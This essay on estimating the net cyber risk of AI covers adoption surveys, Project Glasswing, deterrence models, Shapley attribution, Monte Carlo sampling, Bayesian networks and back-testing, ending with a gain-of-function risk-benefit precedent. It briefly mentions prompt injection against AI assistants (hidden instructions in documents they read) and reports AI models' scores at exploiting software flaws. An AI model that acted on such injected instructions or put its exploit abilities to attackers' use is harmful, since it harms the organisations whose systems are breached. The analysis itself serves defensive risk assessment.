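Adoption also differs by country and task. According to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), 68% of the Indian organisations surveyed had limited or no use of security AI. IBM found that half of breached organisations worldwide used AI agents to hunt for and respond to threats, but only 18% used them to find and manage software flaws. Analysts therefore need different adoption rates when scaling up results about triage and results about patching.

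Adopters may also get less from AI than the trial participants did. In May 2026, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who already used AI. Over the previous year, 63% had spent more time checking its output, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisation. ISC2 didn't ask how often this happened, so those respondents could have seen one wrong outcome in the year or one a day.

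### How many attackers use AI

Much less is known about attackers. Estimates of their number, such as SaferAI's figure of ten ransomware gangs, are mostly guesswork. Criminals don't answer surveys about their tools, so the available figures on AI use come from victims, who often can't tell whether an attacker used it.

IBM's press release says that AI enabled one in four malicious breaches, mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) says that more than one in four organisations reported AI-generated attacks, which is a different claim. About 55% of the breaches were malicious, so one in four malicious breaches would be about 14% of all breaches.

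In ISC2's 2025 study, 23% of respondents had seen suspected AI-powered cyberattacks in the past year, and 40% had seen scams or other manipulation that used AI. Sophos's investigators, however, confirmed an attacker's use of generative AI in only one of their 661 cases. ISC2's respondents reported what they suspected, while Sophos counted only what its staff could prove, so attackers' actual use of AI probably falls somewhere in the wide range between the two.

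The share of breaches caused by attackers with AI is also different from the share of attackers who have AI. If attackers with AI succeed three times as often as the others and make up 10% of all attackers, they could cause 25% of breaches. An analyst who mistook the 25% for the share of attackers with AI, and then multiplied it by their higher success rate, would count the effect of AI twice.

The share of breaches involving AI overstates the harm AI enables, because some of those breaches would have happened without it. Suppose 25 of 100 malicious breaches involved AI, and AI makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed. About 17 of those 25 would have happened anyway, so AI enabled about eight. If the true number involving AI were five, AI would have enabled fewer than two.

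### Who adopts faster

Net risk over the next few years depends partly on whether attackers or defenders adopt AI sooner. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies will be too slow. They call these companies "trailing-edge organizations", meaning those that run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

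Many small companies have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose an attempt on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $10,000, for an expected return of $500. If the attempt takes $1,000 of a hacker's time, nobody attacks. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the chance of success is the same. A trial that measures only success rates would miss this effect.

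Murphy and Stone build on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that more investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. A simple example shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed:

| Share found by attackers | Share found by defenders | Flaws that attackers can use |
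|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

If AI raises both sides from 50% to 90%, defenders benefit. The last row shows the case that worries Murphy and Stone, in which attackers improve while trailing-edge companies do not.

Murphy and Stone argue that AI also helps defenders. It can keep an inventory of a company's systems, which might have revealed the server that Equifax forgot, and they expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting suspicious activity on their networks. Companies that are slow to adopt AI still benefit when their suppliers use it to write safer software. But they think these gains will come slowly, because every company's network is different and old systems are expensive to replace.

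The main dispute is over whether slow companies will speed up once they see the danger. Murphy and Stone believe that most will invest only after an attack. IBM's follow-up research gives some reason for optimism: 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the latest AI models can do, compared with 64% in the original study who planned to do so after a breach. However, all of these organisations had already suffered a breach, and companies don't always spend what they plan to.

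*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), holds that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them monitor more systems and respond immediately. It gives several reasons this could change, including the cost of running the best models. If a thorough check costs $100 per system, a company must pay $100,000 to check all 1,000 of its systems, while an attacker can check ten for $1,000. The price of any given level of capability is falling, which weakens this argument, but attackers who always use the newest model may still have the advantage.

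Another reason is that defenders need more reliable AI than attackers do. An attacker can move on to another target if the AI crashes a server, but a defender's AI that shuts down a hospital's network causes the harm it was supposed to prevent. ISC2's finding that most users spend more time checking AI's output fits this argument, because checking slows defenders down. CNAS also warns that AI could eventually run whole attacks without human help, which would remove the months of planning that complex operations have required.

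In an analysis for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders control the environment in which an attack takes place, so they can delay and obstruct attackers. Lohn thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it reliably does the work that now overwhelms them and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. He calls this outcome "far from guaranteed". AI also makes networks larger and more complex, and AI components can have weaknesses of their own.

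These arguments can be compatible, since large technology companies could become much safer while small firms become less safe. None of the three analyses estimates how losses divide between those groups, a figure needed to calculate exposure-weighted adoption.

### Project Glasswing

Giving defenders early access can influence who adopts AI first. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and open-source developers use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before models this capable became widely available. The project aims for what Varian calls a best shot, because one fix in widely used software can protect organisations outside the project.

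The project has found flaws much faster than developers have fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. In early November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

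The 0.6% figure understates how quickly developers fix flaws, because most of them had not yet received the reports. In September, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but that were not confirmed as fixed, so about 9% of the 2,298 were fixed. Developers also have to check whether each report is right. VulnCheck notes that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

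The ledger also leaves out much of the project, including flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws, over three times the number in the ledger. Anthropic reported in an early update that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. So the total number of fixes is probably far above 217, but outsiders can't check it. Schneier (2026) objected to this lack of verifiability in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, after noting that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch.

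A count of fixes still doesn't measure harm averted. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. If the 217 fixed flaws had the same chance of being used, the fixes would have protected users from about one exploited flaw. That estimate assumes that users install the fixes, and it could easily be too low, because attackers with similar AI might have found many of these flaws themselves. Even one exploited flaw can cause billions of dollars of damage if it is like the one behind WannaCry.

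Anthropic now plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That seems right, because those later steps are where the delays are. Early access prevents harm only if the fixes reach users before attackers get comparable models, and a large list of known but unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

### Attackers who respond to better defence

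Better defence can stop an attack, send it elsewhere, or make it not worth attempting. In Varian's simplest model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, each side has a cost per unit of effort and a value it places on winning. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value. If AI halves both sides' costs, the same side still has the lower ratio, so AI changes who wins only if it helps one side more than the other.

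*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) develops this idea in more detail. In a *Stackelberg* model, one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws before an attack and on repairing damage after one, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The paper concerns attacks on AI systems themselves, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the reasoning could apply to other software.

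The attacker doesn't search at all if:

**discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain × flaws found per dollar**

The discovery rate is how quickly the defender finds and removes flaws. The repair rate matters because the attacker gains only while a successful attack lasts. If the left side is below the threshold on the right, the chance of a successful attack is:

**chance of compromise = 1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate ÷ threshold)**

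In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, both of the defender's rates are 1 and the threshold is 4, so the chance is 50%. If AI doubled both rates, their product would reach 4 and the attacker would give up. If AI also let the attacker find twice as many flaws per dollar, the threshold would rise to 8 and the chance would be 29%. With four times as many, the chance would be 50% again.

If a trial shows that defenders work twice as fast, attacks could therefore stop completely or not change at all. Because of deterrence, a small improvement stops the remaining attacks if it takes a defender past the threshold, and any further improvement adds nothing.

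Even when deterrence is possible, it may cost too much. In another of their examples, full deterrence costs about 3.4 units, but the defender does better by spending 1.4 units and accepting a one-in-three chance of compromise. The expected loss is then 1.6 units, for a total of 3.0. A company that sensibly chooses this option will still suffer attacks, however good its AI is.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data", so none of these percentages is a forecast. They also assume that attackers can observe how good the defence is, which real attackers often learn only by trying. Because their model has only one defender, an attacker who gives up harms no one. But a ransomware gang that gives up on a bank may attack a hospital instead, so an analyst should count a deterred attack as harm averted only if the attacker would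 not find another victim.

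## Calculating the net figure: a worked example with its uncertainty

The example below estimates net risk for one kind of attack, in one region, over one year. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows whether, in a real calculation, each number would come from a trial, from data collected for another purpose ("borrowed"), or from an assumption.

| Input | Value | Where it would come from |
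|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | Assumed |
| Chance of success without AI | 4% | Borrowed from incident data and experts |
| Loss per success | $0.5 million | Borrowed from insurance claims |
| Attackers' chance of success with AI | 6%, or 1.5 times as high | Ratio measured in a trial; assumed to hold for real targets |
| Share of attackers who use AI | 50% | Assumed |
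| Time that AI saves defenders | 30% | Measured in a trial |
| Fall in attackers' success where defenders use AI | 20% | Assumed, given the time saving |
| Exposure-weighted adoption by defenders | 40% | Borrowed from surveys; weighting assumed |

The 20% comes from the earlier race between defender and attacker. Cutting the average response time from 60 minutes to 42 reduced the share of attackers who get past the team, among those who need 30 minutes, from 61% to 49%, a drop of about a fifth. The success rate of the whole attack falls in the same proportion.

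Without AI, the expected annual loss is:

**1,000 attackers × 50 attempts × 4% × $0.5 million = $1.0 billion**

When half the attackers use AI, the average chance of success rises to 5% and the loss to $1.25 billion. Defensive AI then cuts successful attacks by 8% overall (20% × 40%), which lowers the loss to $1.15 billion. Net risk is therefore +$150 million a year, from 300 extra successful attacks.

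Published calculations of this kind usually omit the defensive step. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, using illustrative inputs they chose. They set the benefit of defensive AI to zero and acknowledge that this biases the sign of the result. In the example here, the same assumption would give +$250 million, and the result could be negative only if AI made attackers less effective.

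### Why the two effects don't add up

Defensive AI averts $100 million in losses, which is 8% of $1.25 billion. If attackers had no AI, the same tools would avert 8% of $1.0 billion, or $80 million. The added harm from attackers' AI also depends on which side gets AI first. It is $250 million if attackers do, but $230 million if defenders do, because the loss then rises from $920 million to $1.15 billion.

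| Order of counting | Harm enabled | Harm averted | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' AI first | $250 million | $100 million | +$150 million |
| Defenders' AI first | $230 million | $80 million | +$150 million |
| Average of the two | $240 million | $90 million | +$150 million |

Net risk is the same in every row. But an analyst who estimates each side separately against a world without AI will subtract $80 million from $250 million and get $170 million. That is $20 million too high, because defensive AI also stops 8% of the attackers' extra $250 million.

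The last row is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains the reasoning for financial forecasts. Changing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order of the changes. Averaging each input's amount over every possible order removes that dependence, and the averages still add up to the whole difference. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the rule to expected losses on loans, which also depend on the chance of a bad event and the loss if it happens.

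*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that a shortcut, splitting each interaction equally among the factors that cause it, gives the same answer. Here the interaction is −$20 million, so each side gets −$10 million. Harm enabled falls from $250 million to $240 million, and harm averted rises from $80 million to $90 million. The analyst needs the loss for every combination of factors, so the number of calculations grows from four with two factors to 1,024 with ten.

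Murray and colleagues avoid most of this work in their models of ransomware and other cybercrime by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old value. In the example, attackers' AI contributes ln(1.25) = 0.223 and defenders' AI contributes ln(0.92) = −0.083, regardless of which change is applied first. But these figures are shares of a proportional change, and a budget holder usually wants an amount in dollars.

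The Shapley split is a reasonable way to divide credit or blame, but it is the wrong figure for most decisions. A funder deciding whether to keep paying for the defensive tools should use $100 million, which is what losing them would cost given that attackers already have AI. A laboratory whose model would give both sides these abilities should use the net figure of $150 million.

### Break-even values

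Net risk changes sign when losses with AI equal losses without it. The ratio of the two is:

**(1 + share of attackers using AI × their relative gain) × (1 − adoption × defensive cut)**

In the example this is (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), or 1.15. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss per success cancel out. They determine the size of net risk, but they affect its sign only if AI changes them.

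Attackers' AI raises losses by 25%, so defensive AI has to cut them by 20% to bring them back to $1.0 billion. A tool that cuts attackers' success by 20% can do this only at 100% exposure-weighted adoption, which is unattainable if any victims lack a security team. A tool that cuts success by 30% needs 67% adoption. At the original 40% adoption, the tool would have to cut success by 50%.

The same calculation works for the attackers' inputs. With defensive AI as in the example, net risk is zero if 17% of attackers use AI instead of half, or if half use it but their success rate rises to 4.7% instead of 6%.

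So far the example has held the number of attackers fixed, though no trial measures it. If AI also brings in 10% more attackers, losses before defence rise to $1.375 billion, and defensive AI must cut them by 27%. The 20% tool can no longer do that even if everyone uses it, and the 30% tool needs 91% adoption.

Break-even values are useful when an analyst can defend a range but not a single estimate. Survey figures for adoption run from 28% to about 75%, depending on what counts as using AI. For the 30% tool, the break-even of 67% falls inside that range, so the sign of the net figure depends on which survey is closer to the truth. With a break-even of 100%, the sign is the same for every survey figure in the range.

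### Ranges and Monte Carlo sampling

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. It generously assumes that the trials are larger than most existing ones. The attackers' interval is roughly what a trial with 160 people per group would produce if 40% succeeded without AI and 60% with it. The ranges for the other inputs are judgements.

| Input | Original value | Range | Net risk across the range |
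|---|---|---|---|
| *Measured* | | | |
| Attackers' success ratio in the trial | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | +$12 million to +$334 million |
| Time saved in the defender trial | 30% | 20% to 40% | +$190 million to +$110 million |
| *Borrowed* | | | |
| Annual loss without AI | $1 billion | $0.2 billion to $5 billion | +$30 million to +$750 million |
| Exposure-weighted adoption | 40% | 10% to 70% | +$225 million to +$75 million |
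| *Assumed* | | | |
| Share of attackers using AI | 50% | 10% to 90% | −$34 million to +$334 million |
| Share of the trial's gain that carries over to real attacks | 100% | 20% to 200% | −$34 million to +$380 million |
| Fall in attackers' success from a 30% time saving | 20% | 3% to 50% | +$235 million to zero |
| Change in the number of attackers because of AI | None | −20% to +50% | −$80 million to +$725 million |

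Varying either trial result alone doesn't change the sign of the net figure. Varying any one of three of the four assumed inputs does, and varying the fourth brings the figure to zero. The same 30% time saving can reduce the number of attackers who get through by 3% or by 50%, depending on how much of the response AI speeds up and how long the attackers need. The reduction is 3% if AI speeds up only a 12-minute review within an hour-long response and the attackers need 30 minutes, and 50% if it speeds up the whole response and they need 97 minutes.

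Larger trials would still help. RAND's attack trial was small enough that its interval probably includes no effect, and an interval that wide would also change the sign of the net figure. But once trials reach the size assumed here, finding out how many attackers use AI would do more to establish whether the figure is positive or negative than enlarging the trials further.

Changing one input at a time misses cases where several are wrong together. The Monte Carlo sampling that Murray and colleagues use for attackers' losses covers these cases because every draw varies all the inputs at once. If we calculate net risk for each draw instead, the share of draws above zero is the estimated probability that AI increases losses.

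A small version that can be done by hand varies three of the assumed inputs: the share of attackers using AI, the fall in success from the time saving, and the change in the number of attackers. Each has a 50% chance of keeping its original value and a 25% chance of taking the value at each end of its range, which gives 27 combinations. Net risk has a 64% probability of being positive and a 30% probability of being negative, and is zero otherwise. The average is +$219 million, higher than the original $150 million, mainly because the number of attackers could rise by more than it could fall.

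Treating the two trial results in the same way, with everything else fixed, gives a negative net risk only if the attackers' result is at its lowest and the defenders' is at its highest. That combination has a probability of 6% and gives a net risk of only −$23 million.

These percentages depend on the analyst's assumed ranges and assumed probabilities of 25% and 50%. Sampling only calculates what those assumptions imply, so drawing more samples cannot correct a range that was set too high or too low.

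### When inputs move together

The 27 combinations treat the three inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. If AI becomes easier to use for crime, more of the existing attackers will use it and more people will become attackers. Suppose these two inputs are always both low, both at their original values or both high. Assuming independence would then understate the average net risk only slightly, at $219 million instead of $251 million, but it would put the chance of reaching $1 billion at 5% instead of 19%.

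Links between the two sides can instead narrow the range of net risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developing AI to defend against attacks may also speed up offence, so attackers and defenders may both gain a lot in the same year. With the number of attackers fixed, drawing attackers' use of AI and the defensive cut independently gives a net risk between −$160 million and +$433 million. If the two rise and fall together, the range shrinks to between +$37 million and +$160 million.

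Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI partly to wear down defences. The more AI defenders deploy, the more there is to wear down, so attackers have more reason to invest in AI. An analyst who assumes defenders use more AI but holds attackers' use constant would then overstate the benefit.

The effect of defenders' time savings also depends on attackers' speed. If AI lets attackers finish in 15 minutes instead of 30, the same 30% saving in defenders' time cuts attackers' success by 10% instead of 19%. Net risk in the example then rises from $150 million to about $200 million, even though the defenders' performance has not changed.

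Murray and colleagues take every input in a draw from the same expert, which preserves some links between inputs. This can't capture links between attackers' AI and defenders' AI, because their models leave out defenders' AI. They omit it because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster, but that would be a reason to give defenders' AI a small effect, and hardly justifies leaving it out.

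### Why the average loss is unstable

The example uses a single figure of $0.5 million for the loss per success, but the average loss from cyberattacks is hard to estimate because it can depend on a handful of enormous losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) covers 719 malicious data breaches with recorded losses, and the mean loss is 47 times the median. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval that extends about 55% either side of the mean. Even that is probably too narrow, because the formula works poorly when a few values dominate.

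Statisticians describe such losses with a *power law*:

**chance that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α**

The tail index α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more than twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no limit. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as data is added.

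Real losses are finite, so the calculation can set a maximum loss. This makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the maximum. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and α is 0.65. If no attack can cost more than $10 billion, the average loss is $0.8 million, and the 300 extra successes in the example cost $241 million. Raising the maximum to $100 billion, which allows for attacks that have never happened, increases the average to $1.8 million and more than doubles net risk, to $540 million. The median loss is about $2,900 in both cases.

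The chance of exceeding a stated loss depends less on the assumed maximum. With the same power law, the chance that at least one attack in the year costs over $1 billion is 22% without AI and 25% with AI on both sides, whether the maximum is $10 billion or $100 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected loss. One billion dollars is a natural threshold because two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use it in defining catastrophic risk, as Anterola and colleagues note.

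An analyst still needs to know the tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses complaints about cybercrime, mostly fraud, and its estimate corresponds to an α of about 1.24, for which the mean is finite. With that value and an average loss of $0.5 million, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2.1% without AI and 2.4% with it. The proportional increase is similar, but the probabilities are about a tenth as large. Using a single level also treats a loss of $1.1 billion the same as one of $100 billion, so an analyst should report the chance of exceeding each of several levels.

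The ranges that Murray and colleagues publish from their Monte Carlo model express uncertainty about the expected annual loss. If 5% of their draws exceed some amount, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is above it. The chance that a particular year's losses exceed that amount can be quite different, because losses in a single year may be far from the average when one attack can cost more than all the others.

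### Combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network

The inputs come from trials, surveys, insurance claims and expert guesses, and new evidence on each arrives at different times. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow means that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. When someone learns the value of one node, they can use the rules of probability to update the rest.

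The example is phishing with AI. The attacker nodes include how well the AI writes and how believable the bait is, and the defender nodes include email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Tests of AI models inform the estimate of writing ability, threat reports inform estimates of how attackers behave, and studies of employees inform estimates of how well training works.

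We can build a much smaller network around two results that Jackson and colleagues cite. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model recognised about 97% of phishing emails. The other three numbers are invented. Suppose half of phishing emails come from attackers with AI, 40% go to employees whose filter uses AI, and a filter without AI catches 80%.

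About 13% of the emails get past the filters (0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 20%), and employees click on 33% of those (the average of 54% and 12%). Employees therefore click on about 44 of every 1,000 emails sent, compared with 24 if neither side had AI. The network combines results from an experiment on people with results from a test of a classifier, as a conversion of attacker and defender trials must.

The network can also use a click to estimate the probability that the email's sender used AI. An employee's click raises that probability from 50% to 82% (27 ÷ 33), because emails written with AI get more clicks. This doesn't mean AI caused 82% of the clicks. Human experts in the experiment did about as well as the AI, so AI may mainly lower a skilled attacker's costs. Jackson and colleagues include a node for attacker type, which could represent this difference.

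Updating on new evidence could improve the weakest inputs in the worked example. Suppose an analyst gives a 25% probability to 10% of attackers using AI, 50% to half of them using it, and 25% to 90% using it. Investigators then examine ten attacks by different attackers and find AI in two. If investigators always recognise AI, the probability of the lowest value rises from 25% to 69%. At that value, net risk in the example is negative. But if they recognise AI only half the time, the probability of the lowest value falls to about 10%, because two confirmed cases suggest about four real ones. The same evidence can therefore raise or lower that probability, depending on how reliably investigators recognise AI. A network can show the detection rate as a node, but someone still has to estimate it.

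Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and do not calculate a risk from it. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities, the step a conversion most needs. Larger networks also require many probabilities. A yes-or-no node that depends on five others needs 32, one for each combination of their values, and few of those combinations will have any data. The arrows in a network can't form a loop, so showing how attackers and defenders react to each other requires a series of separate periods.

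Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling can be used together. Murray and colleagues built their models as Bayesian networks, filled them with experts' estimates, and then used Monte Carlo sampling to calculate the results. The paper therefore draws too sharp a contrast between the two methods when it describes Monte Carlo sampling as typically needing established historical data. The two groups later worked together on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which compares their approaches. *Open Problems* notes that some simpler methods of estimating cyber risk treat inputs as independent or nearly so, whereas a network can represent how one input depends on another. This is the best reason to use a network for net risk, because the links between attackers' and defenders' AI can change the answer as much as the inputs themselves.

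## Checking whether a conversion can be believed, and what to report when it cannot

Monte Carlo sampling and Bayesian networks produce a net figure from any inputs, even bad ones. A reviewer therefore has to check the inputs and the links between them, starting with the easiest checks.

### Checks on the calculation

The units in a conversion should cancel. If analysts save 1,000 hours, stop 0.025 attacks per hour saved and avert $10,000 per attack stopped, hours and attacks cancel, leaving $250,000. Writing out the units catches mistakes such as treating a success rate per person as a rate per attempt. Suppose 38% of novices complete an attack chain in eight hours. An analyst who multiplies 38% by 50 attempts a year gets 19 successes per attacker, which assumes eight hours of work on each attempt. If the attempts are ten-minute probes, all 50 add up to about eight hours, and 0.38 successes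 is a better estimate.

After checking the units, the reviewer asks whether each link behind the 0.025 rests on data or a guess, since a figure with correct units can still be wrong. The result is only as reliable as its least certain link. For example, multiplying a success ratio known to within 10% by a guess that could be wrong tenfold gives an answer that could be wrong tenfold.

The attacker and defender figures should also cover the same AI models, date, systems and period. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, come close to this by giving AI agents the same software flaws to exploit and to repair. Subtracting one score from the other can still mislead. In five software environments whose flaws were not public, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 0.22 out of 1 for repair, but Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and Gemini scored 0.04.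 The difference therefore favours attackers for Opus 5 and defenders for Gemini, but only because Gemini is worse at attacking. Heldt and colleagues warn that such a difference is "not a scale-calibrated capability advantage", since an exploit and a repair have to meet different standards to succeed.

The sign of the result should survive reasonable changes to the inputs. A reviewer can test this with break-even values, which vary one input at a time, and by leaving out parts of the data. When Heldt and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, its repair scores were 0.07 higher than its attack scores on average. Without one of the five environments, its attack scores were 0.17 higher than its repair scores, so the conclusion about which side the model helps depended on a single piece of software.

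### Testing the method on past losses

A conversion can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, so the hardest check is whether the method has predicted past losses. In a *back-test*, an analyst picks a past date, such as the end of 2024, and gives the method only the trials, surveys and loss data available then. The method produces a 90% range for losses in 2025, which the analyst compares with what happened. Over many such tests, about 90% of the actual losses should fall inside their ranges. The method should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that losses keep growing at their recent rate, because otherwise the trial results have not improved the prediction.

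Nobody can back-test net risk directly, because nobody observes the same year without AI. In the worked example, losses are $1.0 billion without AI and $1.15 billion with it. Actual losses of $1.15 billion would fit that estimate, but they would fit equally well if AI had changed nothing. Testing predicted differences between attack types is more informative. If a method implies that AI greatly increases one type of attack and hardly affects another, the first should rise relative to the second after capable models come out.

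Incident data make even this hard. Under-reporting doesn't distort the percentage change in attacks if victims always report the same share. But if that share rises from 40% to 46%, recorded attacks grow by 15% with no change in real attacks, an increase as large as AI's entire net effect in the worked example.

Better detection can make recorded intrusions rise while actual intrusions fall. Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions a year and victims notice half of them. Defensive AI then prevents 100 intrusions and helps victims notice 60% of the rest. Recorded intrusions rise from 500 to 540, although actual intrusions fall by 10%.

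Investigators also often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, which makes it hard to check a method's prediction about AI in particular. Since 11 September, a new European law has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited them (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). This should improve counts of exploited flaws, but the law doesn't require anyone to establish whether AI was involved. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI security tools, argues that exploitation by AI agents leaves fainter traces of a human attacker, so "reliable evidence" may become harder to find.

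Rare catastrophes are harder to back-test. If a $10 billion attack has a 5% chance of happening each year, a model that ignores it will look accurate in 19 years out of 20. Waiting for more years of data doesn't help much when AI models change every few months. Back-tests are therefore more useful for frequent events, such as phishing incidents or the time teams take to contain intruders, than for total losses.

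A record of intrusions that security teams contained early would provide some evidence of harm averted, which loss data leave out entirely. As Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, the US aviation regulator created a similar record, a no-fault system for reporting even minor mistakes, after a passenger jet crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people. Another airline had had a near miss from the same cause weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

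### A precedent from virus research

The US government has paid for an assessment weighing a technology's risks against its benefits. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters said it would help scientists prepare for pandemics, while opponents feared that an accident or a theft could start one. In October 2014, the government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and later commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess it. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

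Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarises how his team at Gryphon calculated the risk from accidents:

**risk = chance of an infection outside the laboratory × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak**

The team estimated the chance of an infection using *fault trees*, diagrams that work backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They estimated the chance of escape with a model of random person-to-person transmission, and the number of illnesses and deaths with larger epidemic models. They used Monte Carlo sampling to carry the uncertainty through these calculations.

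The most reliable results were relative. Work with pandemic influenza was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal influenza (range 0.07 to 0.15), probably because it takes place in more secure laboratories. But a ratio doesn't show whether either risk is acceptable. A ratio of a tenth could mean one infection a year from seasonal influenza work and one every ten years from pandemic influenza work, or one a century and one every thousand years.

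Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the assessment, write that the government had asked for absolute risks, but the data didn't exist. They found only one source with direct measurements of human error in biological laboratories, so the team used error rates mainly from aerospace and nuclear power.

The team was able to compare accidents with deliberate acts. If someone secretly infected a member of the public, for instance with a stolen virus, just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. The comparison worked because both start with an infection that may spread, so the same epidemic models apply. The result is a break-even frequency, which doesn't require an estimate of how often such acts will happen.

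Gryphon had no such link for the benefits. It reviewed the published arguments, interviewed researchers, and described which studies were critical and which had alternatives. For example, it judged that altering which species a coronavirus can infect was critical for developing animal models of the disease, but it did not estimate how many lives this might save.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised the government on the pause, discussed the results in January 2016. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2016), its working group found the assessment thorough but said the risks and benefits were not in comparable terms. Stephen Eubank of Virginia Tech made the same criticism and added that a pandemic would affect the whole world, while the benefits might not reach everyone.

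Critics disagreed about which way the assessment was biased. Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security thought it overstated the benefits and mostly reflected the opinions of the research's supporters. Kanta Subbarao of the National Institutes of Health thought it understated the risk of not doing the research. When David Relman of Stanford asked whether Gryphon had interviewed scientists who avoid gain-of-function work, the team said that few had responded. With no numbers for the benefits, it was hard to show how much this mattered.

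Ron Fouchier, who worked on such viruses in the Netherlands, objected that the absolute risk estimates were hypothetical because no laboratory infections with the relevant viruses had been recorded. Casagrande agreed that they were the weakest part and said policy should not rest on them. Yet he and Ritterson later wrote that the lack of absolute numbers had left the acceptable level of risk unresolved and distracted from the policy debate.

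The report's length also made it hard to check. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, commented only on the chapter on accidents because he had less than a month to review about a thousand pages. If critics don't have time to work through a conversion, it may go unchallenged even if it is wrong.

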